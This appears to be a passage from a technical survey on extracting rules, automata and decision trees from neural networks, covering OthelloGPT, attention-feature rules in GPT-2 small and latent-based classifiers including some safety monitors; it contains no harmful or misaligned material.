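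Gan and colleagues also prove that writing down intermediate results can keep a tree from growing exponentially. A tree that computes the parity of 30 switches in one go (whether an odd or even number are on) needs about a billion leaves. A tree can instead output "odd" or "even" after each switch, using its previous output and the next switch to choose the next output. This tree needs only four leaves and runs 30 times. The proof shows that such trees exist, but not that a learning algorithm would find them.

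### Finite automata

The parity procedure is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. Automata handle sequences of any length, so they are a natural choice for extracting rules from recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a vector after each one.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which they could check by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which string they differ. Nobody can answer the second query exactly in practice, so Weiss and colleagues grouped the network's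 vectors into a small number of regions, treated the regions as the states of a second automaton, and looked for strings on which the two automata disagreed. They then ran each such string through the network. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* used the string to improve it; otherwise they divided the regions more finely.

The method worked very well on simple languages. On seven standard test languages with two symbols and at most five states, it recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each time. It also exposed an error that ordinary testing had missed in a network trained to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 characters. The network made no mistakes on its 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but the method quickly found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". Extraction failed on that network, however. After about three minutes, L* produced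 a 134-state automaton that was barely better than chance on the training strings, and it had not found a good one by the 400-second time limit.

A language model's vocabulary would make this much harder, because L* has to try every symbol in every state. An automaton with 134 states has 5,092 transitions if there are 38 symbols and 6.7 million if there are 50,257. An automaton that modeled language would also need far more states, because its only memory is its current state. It needs a separate state for every combination of facts that could affect what comes next. Remembering which of 1,000 names belongs to the hero takes 1,000 states, and remembering the villain's name as well takes nearly a million.

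Attention causes a further problem because a transformer has access to every earlier position, rather than compressing the text so far into one fixed-size vector that it updates with each token. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and ran L* on that network. When the transformer had learned a simple language perfectly, the automaton usually matched it perfectly too. In the main tests, when the transformer had learned a language almost perfectly, the automaton agreed with it on at least 95% of strings. But on four of the five languages that the transformer failed to learn, agreement fell to between 69% and 76%. A correct automaton for binary numbers divisible by three needs three states, but the extracted one had around 30 and agreed with the transformer on 69% of strings.

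Zhang and colleagues take the extra states as evidence that the transformer had memorised sequences instead of learning the pattern. They may be right, but the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 65% of strings, so some of the extra states could exist only because it imitated the transformer poorly. Programs in RASP, a language with operations modelled on attention, may suit transformers better than automata do.

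Extraction from a language model has worked when researchers restricted the model's output. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, extracted probabilistic automata from GPT-2. When GPT-2 could write only the digits of numbers between 0 and 1, statistical tests on 10,000 samples could not distinguish the automaton's numbers from GPT-2's. With all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens allowed, the distributions matched at a coarse level but differed clearly in finer tests.

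They also extracted an automaton for sentences that begin "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" and end with one of ten fields. For the man, the most likely field was medicine, at 57%. When they changed how the software divided words into tokens, so that "medicine" became three tokens instead of one, the most likely field became art, at 72%. Small automata can describe GPT-2 within a narrow setting, but the description can become wrong even if the only change is how the same words are divided into tokens.

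## Trees that describe single units of an Othello-playing transformer

The methods for next-word prediction were all attempts to replace a whole model. Trees can also describe a model's individual units without replacing the model. Some of the best results come from OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It processes a sequence of moves much as a language model processes a sequence of words, but a short list of facts about the board fully describes each position.

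### From moves to a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place each new disc on an empty square so that it traps an unbroken straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, and the model gets no other information about the board or the rules. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening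 moves.

Moves are poor split variables. If D3 appears in the sequence, there is a disc on D3, but its colour depends on who played it and on every later move that flipped it. A tree that splits on moves would need separate branches to track those flips. The current state of D3 is a much better variable, and OthelloGPT computes it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used linear probes, which read a property from a layer's activations by taking weighted sums, to classify each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or holding an opponent's disc ("theirs"). The probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Linear probes for black and white had reached only about 75%, so the model evidently represents the board from the current player's point of view.

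Nanda and colleagues also edited this internal board. They shifted the activations to flip one disc, then compared the model's predictions with the moves legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it, which is strong evidence that the model uses its internal board to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models also came to represent the board when trained on Othello.

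Given the board, the rules for legal moves are short. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,036 patterns on the whole board that can make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for each playable square. The corner A1 has 18, such as "A1 is empty, B1 is theirs and C1 is mine". A single tree for A1 that checked the three directions out of the corner one after another would need 686 leaves, because it would have to repeat the later checks on every branch where an earlier direction failed. A network can avoid this repetition by using different units for different patterns and adding up their outputs. Trees for single units can therefore be small even when a tree for the whole decision is large.

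### One tree per unit

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate tree to each unit in the model's feedforward layers. The trees could use 320 yes/no variables. Of these, 192 record whether each of the 64 squares is "mine", "theirs" or "empty", 64 record the square of the last move, and 64 record which discs that move flipped.

Most of the trees are regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class. They have a depth of four, so at most 16 leaves, and Singh and colleagues trained them on positions from 6,000 games. They scored each tree by

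R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean activation),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a tree that always predicts the mean. In layer 5 (the sixth, since the count starts at zero), 913 of the 2,048 units had an R² above 0.7. The trees thus describe about 45% of the layer's units fairly well, though an R² of 0.7 still leaves 30% of the variation unexplained.

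The trees did better than two simpler methods, Lasso and RIPPER. Lasso predicts a unit's activation with a weighted sum and pushes most of the weights to zero. RIPPER is an older algorithm that learns short if-then rules for whether a unit is on, and its comparison with the trees used F1 scores. Lasso was at a disadvantage because it had no threshold. A unit can detect that several conditions hold together by adding them up and responding only if the total is high enough, so a weighted sum followed by a threshold might have done much better.

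To turn a tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues divide its leaves into a high and a low group, with the cut-off that makes the activations within each group as similar as possible. Each path to a high leaf gives one rule, and OR joins the rules. They also tidy up the conditions, so that "not theirs and not empty" becomes "mine". For unit 766 in layer 5, the result is:

- D1 is empty AND E2 is theirs AND F3 is mine, OR
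- D1 is empty AND E2 is theirs AND F3 is theirs AND G4 is mine.

The tree predicts an activation of 1.54 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. All four squares are on one diagonal, so the unit seems to detect that D1 is a legal move along it. D1 is also legal if E2, F3 and G4 are all theirs and H5, the diagonal's fifth square, is mine, but the description doesn't include this pattern. Either the unit does not respond to it or the tree is too small to show it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss a conjunction of five conditions.

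### Replacing and removing the units

A tree can have a high R² and still miss the part of a unit's activity that matters, so Singh and colleagues tested the trees inside the model. They replaced all units whose trees had an R² above 0.7 with those trees, across several layers at once. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its probabilities changed little. Removing the same units, or fixing each at its average activation, made the model much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6. So the variation that the trees miss seems to matter little for predicting legal moves.

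This was still far from a version of OthelloGPT made of rules. The trees did not replace the attention heads, the last layer or the poorly described units, which were most of the units in layer 5. The trees also used the true board, computed by a program that follows the rules of Othello, although trees that used the board decoded from the model by probes were about as accurate.

A second experiment tested whether the rules identify what each unit does. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They picked one as the target, used the trees' rules to find the units that respond to it, and set those units to zero in positions that contained only the target pattern. As a control, they set the same units to zero in positions that contained only the other pattern. If the rules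 are right, the move's probability should fall much more in the first case. The table shows how often the probability fell below a given share of its original value, for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area.

| Probability falls below | Target pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
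| 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |

On the strictest measure, the effect is ten times as common with the target pattern as with the control (0.077 against 0.0076). The ratio falls to about four when the 12 squares next to the centre are included. The units therefore contribute to the moves that their rules describe, but they are usually not necessary for them. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability.

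Part of the reason may be that a third pattern also made the move legal in some positions, which Singh and colleagues do not mention excluding. The model also has other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it sometimes identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finishes computing the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) proposed and then disproved a theory of how the feedforward layers work out which discs flip. Maar took this as mild evidence against the idea that individual units carry out readable rules, but had tested only a narrow set of rules.

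### Latents on a smaller board

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, fitted trees to predict latents instead of units. Other work uses latents as split variables. Zhang's transformer plays on a 6-by-6 board and is much smaller, with six layers and vectors of 128 numbers instead of 512. About 99.6% of its top-ranked moves are legal.

For each layer, Zhang trained a transcoder for the feedforward part and a sparse autoencoder for the layer's output. Each had 8,192 latents, though many never became active. The model's accuracy stayed above 99.2% with any one of these twelve networks inserted, so the latents preserve nearly everything the model needs to predict legal moves.

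Each tree predicted whether one latent was active, using about 700 yes/no variables. These covered the state of each square, the recent moves, the number of discs, the number of legal moves and which edges were full. Trees could have up to ten levels. For each latent, Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best tree if none reached that score. The table gives the share of analysed latents whose trees exceeded each score.

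| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.99 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Many latents in the first layers need only one or two tests, such as "nobody has played on square 16". Later layers have to combine facts about several squares to find legal moves, and the share of nearly perfect trees falls steadily. The share that meets the looser standard does not fall steadily, and for the transcoder it rises again in the last two layers. So most late latents still approximately follow the state of the game, but their trees are often hard to read. In layer 4, 74% of the transcoder latents that Zhang counts as interpretable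 need trees with five to ten levels, and Zhang describes most of the trees in layer 5 as too complex for people to understand.

Zhang also edited individual latents. In one position, Zhang swapped the activations of two layer-0 latents, one for "the last move was on square 32" and one for "the last move was on square 18". The probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, while that of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Switching off nine layer-4 latents that represented an opponent's disc on square 8 had a weaker effect. The probability of a move legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, but that of the moves that should have become illegal fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. All six of Zhang's editing experiments used a single game.

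### Why some latents have no good tree

A tree might fail because it is too simple or because its variables omit information it needs. Zhang trained random forests on the same variables to distinguish between these explanations. Each forest combines the predictions of 100 trees, so it can represent more complicated rules but is no longer readable.

| Which method exceeds an F1 of 0.90? | Transcoder latents | Autoencoder latents |
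|---|---|---|
| Both the single tree and the forest | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |

Zhang concludes that the main bottleneck is missing descriptions of the board. If even a forest can't predict a latent, the list of variables probably lacks the concept that latent represents. The autoencoder results support this, but for the transcoders the two kinds of failure are equally common. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Zhang's layer-by-layer counts, in which single trees exceeded 0.90 for only about 50% of autoencoder latents, not 70%.

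The variables may already contain the information needed to describe a unit that the trees leave unexplained. They include the state of every square, from which legal moves and flips follow. Zhang thinks most of the unexplained latents in layer 4 compute the directions and positions of flips. A tree would have to reconstruct these from many squares, much as it has to reconstruct a count to compute a majority. Adding a variable such as "a move on D1 would flip E2" might make the tree small again, but someone has to think of that variable first.

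### Did superposition limit the earlier trees?

Zhang argues that superposition explains why Singh and colleagues only reached an R² of about 0.8, while trees for latents could exceed an F1 of 0.99. This is plausible, since a unit that mixes several features is hard to describe with a small tree. But comparing the two studies can't establish it, because they differ in the board, the network, the variables and the maximum tree depth.

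They also use different scores. R² measures how well a tree predicts the size of an activation, while F1 only measures how well it predicts whether the latent is active. Suppose a unit is active in 10% of positions, with an activation of 1 in half of them and 3 in the other half. A tree that finds exactly those positions but always predicts 2 has an F1 of 1 and an R² of 0.78. A gap of this size could therefore appear without any superposition.

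Some feedforward units in the original OthelloGPT also reach the higher score without a dictionary. Lin and colleagues found 610 such units, whose activity matched a set of board patterns with an F1 above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. Each set could include several patterns that make the same move legal, so it could be longer than a four-level tree allows. These units are only about 4% of the total, but nearly perfect trees are also uncommon among latents. Across all layers, about 7% of the transcoder latents and 14% of the autoencoder latents that Zhang analysed have one.

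Superposition may still matter more in Zhang's network, which has only 512 units in each feedforward layer. Lin and colleagues suggest that OthelloGPT is much larger than its task requires, so it has enough units to represent patterns separately, while a smaller model might have to use the same units for several patterns. Fitting the same trees to Zhang's units, with the same variables and score, would test this directly, but Zhang does not report that comparison.

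### What Othello supplies

These studies began with a list of variables that someone who knows the game can write down. A short program computes their exact values in every position, and random play provides as many positions as the trees need. The rules also determine which moves should become legal or illegal after an edit, so researchers don't have to rely only on their own impression of an explanation. Other tasks with known rules offer similar advantages. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), for example, studies a transformer that decides whether simple logical formulas can be true, and describes some of its units as checking the formula under particular assignments of true and false.

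Natural language has no such list. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) had already described single units with logical formulas, but its method needs a supplied set of concepts. For language, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, the formulas mostly test which words are present. This is like describing OthelloGPT's units by the moves in the sequence instead of the state of the board. Describing a unit that responds to sarcasm, or to a character's mistaken belief, would require variables that no short program can compute from the text. Language also has no rules that specify exactly how the next word should change if a researcher alters such a feature.

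Even in Othello, the board is a good set of variables only if the model responds the same way to identical boards. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite work by Vafa and others on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. That model can accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. No tree that tests only the current board can reproduce this difference, whatever its size.

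## Rules for attention features in GPT-2 small

The Othello trees needed a list of board facts from someone who knows the game. For a language model, the latents of a sparse autoencoder might replace that list. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) used latents to write rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. This is decompositional extraction in the old sense, because each rule relates one latent in a head's output to the latents in its input.

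Earlier work on circuits of latents mostly treated a head's attention pattern on a particular text as given. A concurrent article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, traced how these patterns arise on single prompts. Friedman and colleagues wanted rules that hold for every text.

### From a head to pairs of latents

An attention head reads one vector at each position. Friedman and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 latents to write each vector as a sum of latents weighted by their activations, and left out the small remaining error. They also trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 latents on each head's output. The rules are meant to predict when one of these output latents is active.

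The head first decides where to look. It gives each position a raw score by multiplying the vector at the current position with the vector at the other one, using a fixed table of weights. Both vectors are sums, so the product is a sum over pairs, just as (a + b)(c + d) is ac + ad + bc + bd:

raw score of position i = sum over all pairs (q, k) of [activation of q at the current position] × [activation of k at position i] × A(q, k)

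Here q is a query latent, active at the current position, and k is a key latent, active at the position being considered. A(q, k) is the pair's attention score, which depends only on the model's weights. The head converts the raw scores into attention weights with softmax.

The head then passes information on. Each key latent has a value score V(k), also fixed by the weights, which measures how strongly it raises or lowers the output latent when the head attends to it:

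activation of the output latent = ReLU(sum over positions i of [attention weight on i] × [sum over k of (activation of k at i) × V(k)])

Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical latent that makes "English" a likely next word after "speak". In their example, one key latent responds to Toronto and Vancouver, with an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1. Another responds to Montreal, where most people speak French, and has an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.5. All activations are 1, and four other words have scores of zero.

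| Cities in the text | Weight on Toronto and Vancouver | Weight on Montreal | Output latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.65 | – | 0.65 |
| Toronto, Montreal | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Toronto, Vancouver, Montreal | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

Montreal switches the latent off partly because its value score is negative and partly because it takes attention away from Toronto. Adding Vancouver switches the latent back on because the two English-speaking cities together outweigh Montreal.

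### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

The three rows show the three kinds of rule in the study. A skip-gram rule promotes an output latent when one word appears before another, with anything in between. An absence rule suppresses the latent when a particular word is present. The result of a counting rule depends on how often a word appears, or on whether it appears more often than another.

GPT-2 small has examples of all three. One latent in the first layer is active on "then" in texts such as "If that's his attitude, then", and the single rule "If ... then" explains most of its behaviour. Another responds to texts about cars, and describing it takes a longer list of rules, with keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" and queries such as "cruise" and "seat". The list is still easy to read because any one rule is enough to activate the latent.

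A third latent is usually active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but not in "http://twitter.com". The table shows some of the scores.

| Output latent | Key | Value score | Query | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If ... then" | If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 |
| Cars | vehicle | 0.145 | cruise | 0.128 |
| Web addresses | :// | 0.119 | com | 0.079 |
| Web addresses, suppressed | twitter | −0.007 | com | 0.097 |

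The value score of "twitter" is barely negative, so the word seems to suppress the latent mainly by drawing attention away from "://".

There is less evidence for counting rules. Friedman and colleagues show a first-layer latent that tends to activate more strongly when "games" appears several times, but they found only a few such cases.

### Why activating examples hide absence rules

Researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly. For the web-address latent, those texts contain many addresses and no "twitter", but they also lack thousands of other words, so a reader can't tell from them that this absence matters. The reader would also need to see a Twitter address on which the latent stays off. A random sample of inactive texts is unlikely to include one, since most of those texts contain no web address.

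Writing the labels in a more formal language does not solve this. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each latent's top ten examples and describe the latent as a pattern, such as a political title followed by a surname. The patterns were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions and much shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for one standard method. But the pattern language cannot express "not" or "at least three times". Boggust and colleagues surveyed thousands of latents and added elements to the language until it could describe every latent they examined. They never needed "not", which is what one would expect if activating examples hide absence rules.

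### Choosing the rules

With 24,576 latents, there are about 604 million possible query-key pairs. For each output latent, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 keys with the highest value scores, then the 100 queries with the highest attention scores for each of those keys. This leaves 10,000 candidate pairs, which they rank in one of two ways.

The weight-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by the key's value score and needs no text. The gradient-based ranking attaches a multiplier, initially 1, to each pair's attention score. It then measures how much a slight change in the multiplier would change the output latent's activation, averaged over a small set of training texts.

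The extracted description joins the top-ranked pairs of query and key latents with OR. It predicts that the output latent is active if, for any pair, the query latent is active at the current token and the key latent is active at that token or an earlier one. These rules resemble n-gram rules with gaps, but they come from the model's weights and gradients rather than counts in the training text.

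Starting from value scores can miss pairs. A head might always attend to the previous word and activate an output latent if that word is an adjective. Position latents would then determine where the head attends, and adjective latents would determine what it passes on, but the method searches for keys that do both. It also treats each pair separately, although attention between "If" and "then" might be strong only when they are close together. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

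### How well the rules predict activations

For each head, Friedman and colleagues randomly chose 100 output latents that were active often enough to test. The positive examples for each latent were the texts that activated it most, cut off at the position being tested. The negative examples were an equal number of random texts in which it was inactive. The paper's main text describes 100 examples of each kind, split between training and evaluation, while its appendix describes 150 of each, split three ways. Either way, the test uses about 50 of each.

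The results are plotted for lists of roughly ten to a thousand pairs, and longer lists generally do better. The gradient-based ranking reaches higher recall with fewer pairs but has lower precision. The F1 score is generally lower in later layers, where the lists also need more pairs. Friedman and colleagues think the latents themselves may partly explain this.

They conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules can describe a majority of the latents well, but they give no cut-off for "well". On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive cases, a rule that always predicts "active" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The average F1 scores for the layers shown range from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so some of the shorter lists do worse than this rule. The precision figures for short lists are also inflated, because a list that never predicts "active" gets a precision of 1 by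 convention.

A balanced test also makes false alarms look less serious than they would be in ordinary text. Suppose a list of rules detects 80% of active cases and wrongly predicts "active" in 20% of inactive ones. Its precision is 80% on the balanced test, but only about 4% in real text if the latent is active at 1% of positions. A related problem, noted in the appendix, is that random negative examples rarely resemble the positive ones. A rule that fires on every web address, for example, would hardly ever be tested on a Twitter address.

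### How common are absence rules?

Friedman and colleagues looked for absence rules by taking the strongest pair for each output latent and searching for a distractor, a third latent that attracts the query more strongly than the key does and has a negative value score. They report the share of latents with a distractor inconsistently: over a fourth in the first layer (abstract), over a third (introduction), and "the majority" (results section). The appendix has only a plot by layer, in which the share rises with depth, so the figures may refer to different layers.

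The criterion is also easy to meet, because any of the 24,576 input latents can be the distractor. If ten of them attract the query more strongly than the key does, and each independently has an even chance of a negative value score, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will qualify. A slightly negative value score, like that of "twitter", is enough.

The activations provide better evidence. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, and the output latent was less active in those examples on average. For latents in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also added one to four copies of the distracting word to the beginning of real examples, and the average activation fell as they added more. They do not report a comparison with neutral words, which would also take some attention, so it is unclear how much of the fall is specific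 to the distractor.

The F1 scores cover only skip-gram rules. Nobody has yet shown how much the predictions would improve with absence and counting rules included.

### From one latent to the whole model

A hundred short rules for one latent may be readable, but even a small 2019 model like GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. With 2,048 latents per head, there are about 295,000 latents. At 100 rules each, the attention heads alone would need up to 29 million rules.

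These rules also leave much of the computation unexplained. In the first layer, each input vector comes from a token and its position, so a rule can refer to actual words. In later layers, rules refer to latents that other heads and the feedforward layers helped compute. Friedman and colleagues note that tracing these rules back to words while ignoring the feedforward layers would give an incomplete result.

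Even without feedforward layers, substitution would multiply the rules as it did in DeepRED. Suppose every latent needs 100 rules, each with one query and one key. A first-layer latent then has 100 rules about words. Each rule for a second-layer latent refers to two first-layer latents, so substitution gives 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, rules about words. A third-layer latent would have 10¹⁴. Some of these rules would overlap or contradict each other, but the list would still be far too long to read. Keeping the intermediate latents in the rules avoids this multiplication, but the rules are then readable only if a person can understand those latents.

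### Replacing heads with programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) put short Python programs into the model to see whether it still worked, a test Friedman and colleagues did not run on their rules. A language model wrote the programs after seeing where each head attended in simple children's stories. Each program takes only the text as input and predicts the head's attention weights, but not the information the head passes on.

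Replacing a quarter of the heads with their best-fitting programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. However, many of the programs just attend to the first token, and the heads they replace may contribute little. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, removing up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them. In GPT-2 small, replacement always gave lower perplexity than removal, but the two performed almost the same on question-answering tests until about half of the heads had been removed or replaced. Hayes and colleagues started with the heads whose programs fit best, and acknowledge that many heads have no good program yet.

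### Reading latents from the weights

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to describe transcoder latents in GPT-2 and two newer models from the weights alone. Their method, WeightLens, finds tokens with an unusually strong connection to a latent, either directly or through latents in earlier layers. It then runs the model on each token and keeps those that activate the latent.

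For latents that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the descriptions matched or exceeded those from existing methods. Latents that depend on context have no stable list of tokens, so for these Golimblevskaia and colleagues went back to collecting activations from a large set of texts and having a language model describe them. This fits the idea that context is a large part of the difficulty.

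Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied much the same attention score between pairs of latents to larger models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They looked for query latents that would place more than 95% of their attention on ten key latents if they could attend to every latent in the dictionary. They then switched off each such latent on the text that activated it most, and did the same with a comparison latent active at the same position. The change in attention was typically between 43 and 2,161 times as large for the selected latents, depending on the model and layer. The weights therefore help identify latents that affect attention, but Liu and Deng did not turn the scores into rules or measure how well they predict activations across ordinary texts.

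They also found that only about a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2 promote a coherent group of output words. This share depends on thresholds they chose partly by inspection, but it suggests that a word or topic is often a poor description of what a latent does.

Friedman and colleagues had suggested that the rules might improve if researchers trained autoencoders directly on a head's query and key vectors. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for a head that helps carry the plural from a subject to the point where the model predicts the verb. If one of the dictionary's 1,024 latents represented "plural subject", removing it should have broken this connection, while removing most others should have had little effect. Instead, about 113 different latents each cut the connection by more than half when removed. After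 comparing the dictionary with random directions, the researchers judged it not useful for explaining attention and abandoned it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes a way to find the features that queries and keys share without training an autoencoder.

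## Decision trees over the latents of a language model's sparse autoencoder

Friedman and colleagues wrote rules about latents to describe attention heads. A simpler proposal is to use a decision tree that splits on latents to predict either a label for a whole text, such as "spam", or the language model's own decision about the text. Zhang's work on Othello went in the opposite direction, using trees to predict latents from facts about the board.

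The case for using latents as split variables is fairly strong. Unlike a pixel or a token, a latent can represent something close to a concept, such as asking for permission, however the text words it. A latent can also reflect context, because the autoencoder reads the model's activations after the model has combined each token with other parts of the text. If "good" and "not good" activate different latents, the tree doesn't need a separate branch for "not". *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool for exploring latents in which copying a snippet out of a news article could change how strongly the snippet activated a latent.

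Latents are also sparse. In the dictionary behind that tool, only 8 of 6,144 latents are active at each token, so whether a latent is active is a natural yes/no test. Latents come from the model's own activations, whereas metafeatures came only from the data.

### From a text to a tree

Suppose a landlord uses a language model to find tenants' messages that ask to keep a pet, and we want a tree that reproduces the model's decisions. We first run the messages through the model and record each token's activation vector at one layer. The autoencoder then turns each vector into latents. If it has 16,384 latents, a 50-token message becomes a table with 50 rows and 16,384 columns.

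A tree needs one row per message, so the next step is to pool the activations across tokens. This usually means taking each latent's highest activation in the message, or keeping only the activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole message.

Most latents have nothing to do with pets, so we select a few candidates. A common score is the difference between how often a latent is active in pet requests and how often it is active in other messages. A latent that is active in 70% of pet requests and 5% of other messages scores 0.65. A standard learner such as CART grows a tree from the highest-scoring candidates. To read the tree, we replace each latent's number with its label, usually written by another language model.

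Scoring latents one at a time can miss pairs that are informative only together. Keeping too few latents also limits any classifier, because texts with different labels can end up with the same values for every latent kept. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, measured this on the task of recognising sadness in tweets. Such collisions affected 95% of the examples with eight yes/no variables and 0.2% with 128.

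### Trees and small rules in practice

Few published studies seem to have fitted trees to latents. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early attempt to detect prompts that ask for harmful information about biological weapons, which they describe as preliminary. Their trees did worse than logistic regression on the same latents, but better than trees that split on the raw activations. We would expect the improvement over raw activations if better split variables help.

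They also show a two-level tree with three latents, which respond to mentions of dangerous pathogens, to ways of turning something into an aerosol, and to ways of keeping a pathogen viable. All the thresholds are close to zero, so each node tests only whether its latent is active, and the tree looks like a rule that an expert might have written.

Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features*, a tutorial notebook from an interpretability company, gives less encouraging results. It uses latents from Llama 3 8B to classify financial news as good or bad for investors. The best trees with one, two and three latents had F1 scores of 0.69, 0.72 and 0.73, but always answering "good" would score about 0.67 if half the news were good. These scores are also too favourable, because the notebook tries all 98,770 combinations of three latents from 85 candidates and keeps the one that does best on the test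 data. That combination includes a latent for currency symbols and another for suppressed negative emotions, neither of which has an obvious connection to whether the news is good or bad.

The company Variance has described an exploratory threat classifier built on latents from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Variance used little data and no standard benchmark, and some of the latents were hard to interpret. A public autoencoder may also lack the latents that such a classifier needs most. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents from its autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, and about 30% from the one for Llama 3.1 8B, because it considered them harmful. This filtering might remove, for example, a latent for planning an attack.

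Other monitoring systems use rules without growing a tree. *ConceptGuard* (2025) blocks a prompt if an and/or formula over latents is true. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies rules to named elements that it reads from activations, such as "making a threat" and "payment processing".

*GateWatch*, by Spanioli and David, has the most useful measurements. It builds small Boolean rules from latents of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B for 24 classification tasks. Each input to a rule records whether a latent is active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. A rule combines its inputs with up to five logic gates, such as "and", "or" and "exactly one of".

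| Classifier | What it can read | Latents used | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | – | 83.8% |
| Logistic regression on latents | Layer 20, last token | 265 on average | 81.7% |
| Rule with up to five gates | All layers and tokens | 3.8 on average | 80.5% |
| Rule with up to five gates | Layer 20, last token | – | 74.0% |

A rule over about four latents came within 3.4 points of the best opaque classifier, but only because its latents could come from any layer and token. When limited to the same layers and tokens as the other classifiers, the rule scored 7.6 points below logistic regression on latents.

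Spanioli and David also trained a decision tree, logistic regression, XGBoost (which combines many trees) and a small neural network on the latents that the rules had selected. All four classifiers had average accuracies between 80.4% and 80.6%. Four yes/no inputs have only 16 possible combinations, so one kind of classifier is unlikely to beat another by much. The result is therefore compatible with Bricken and colleagues' finding that trees did worse. Logistic regression has an advantage when it can add up weak evidence from hundreds of latents, as in the earlier majority example.

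### How much latents reveal about a text

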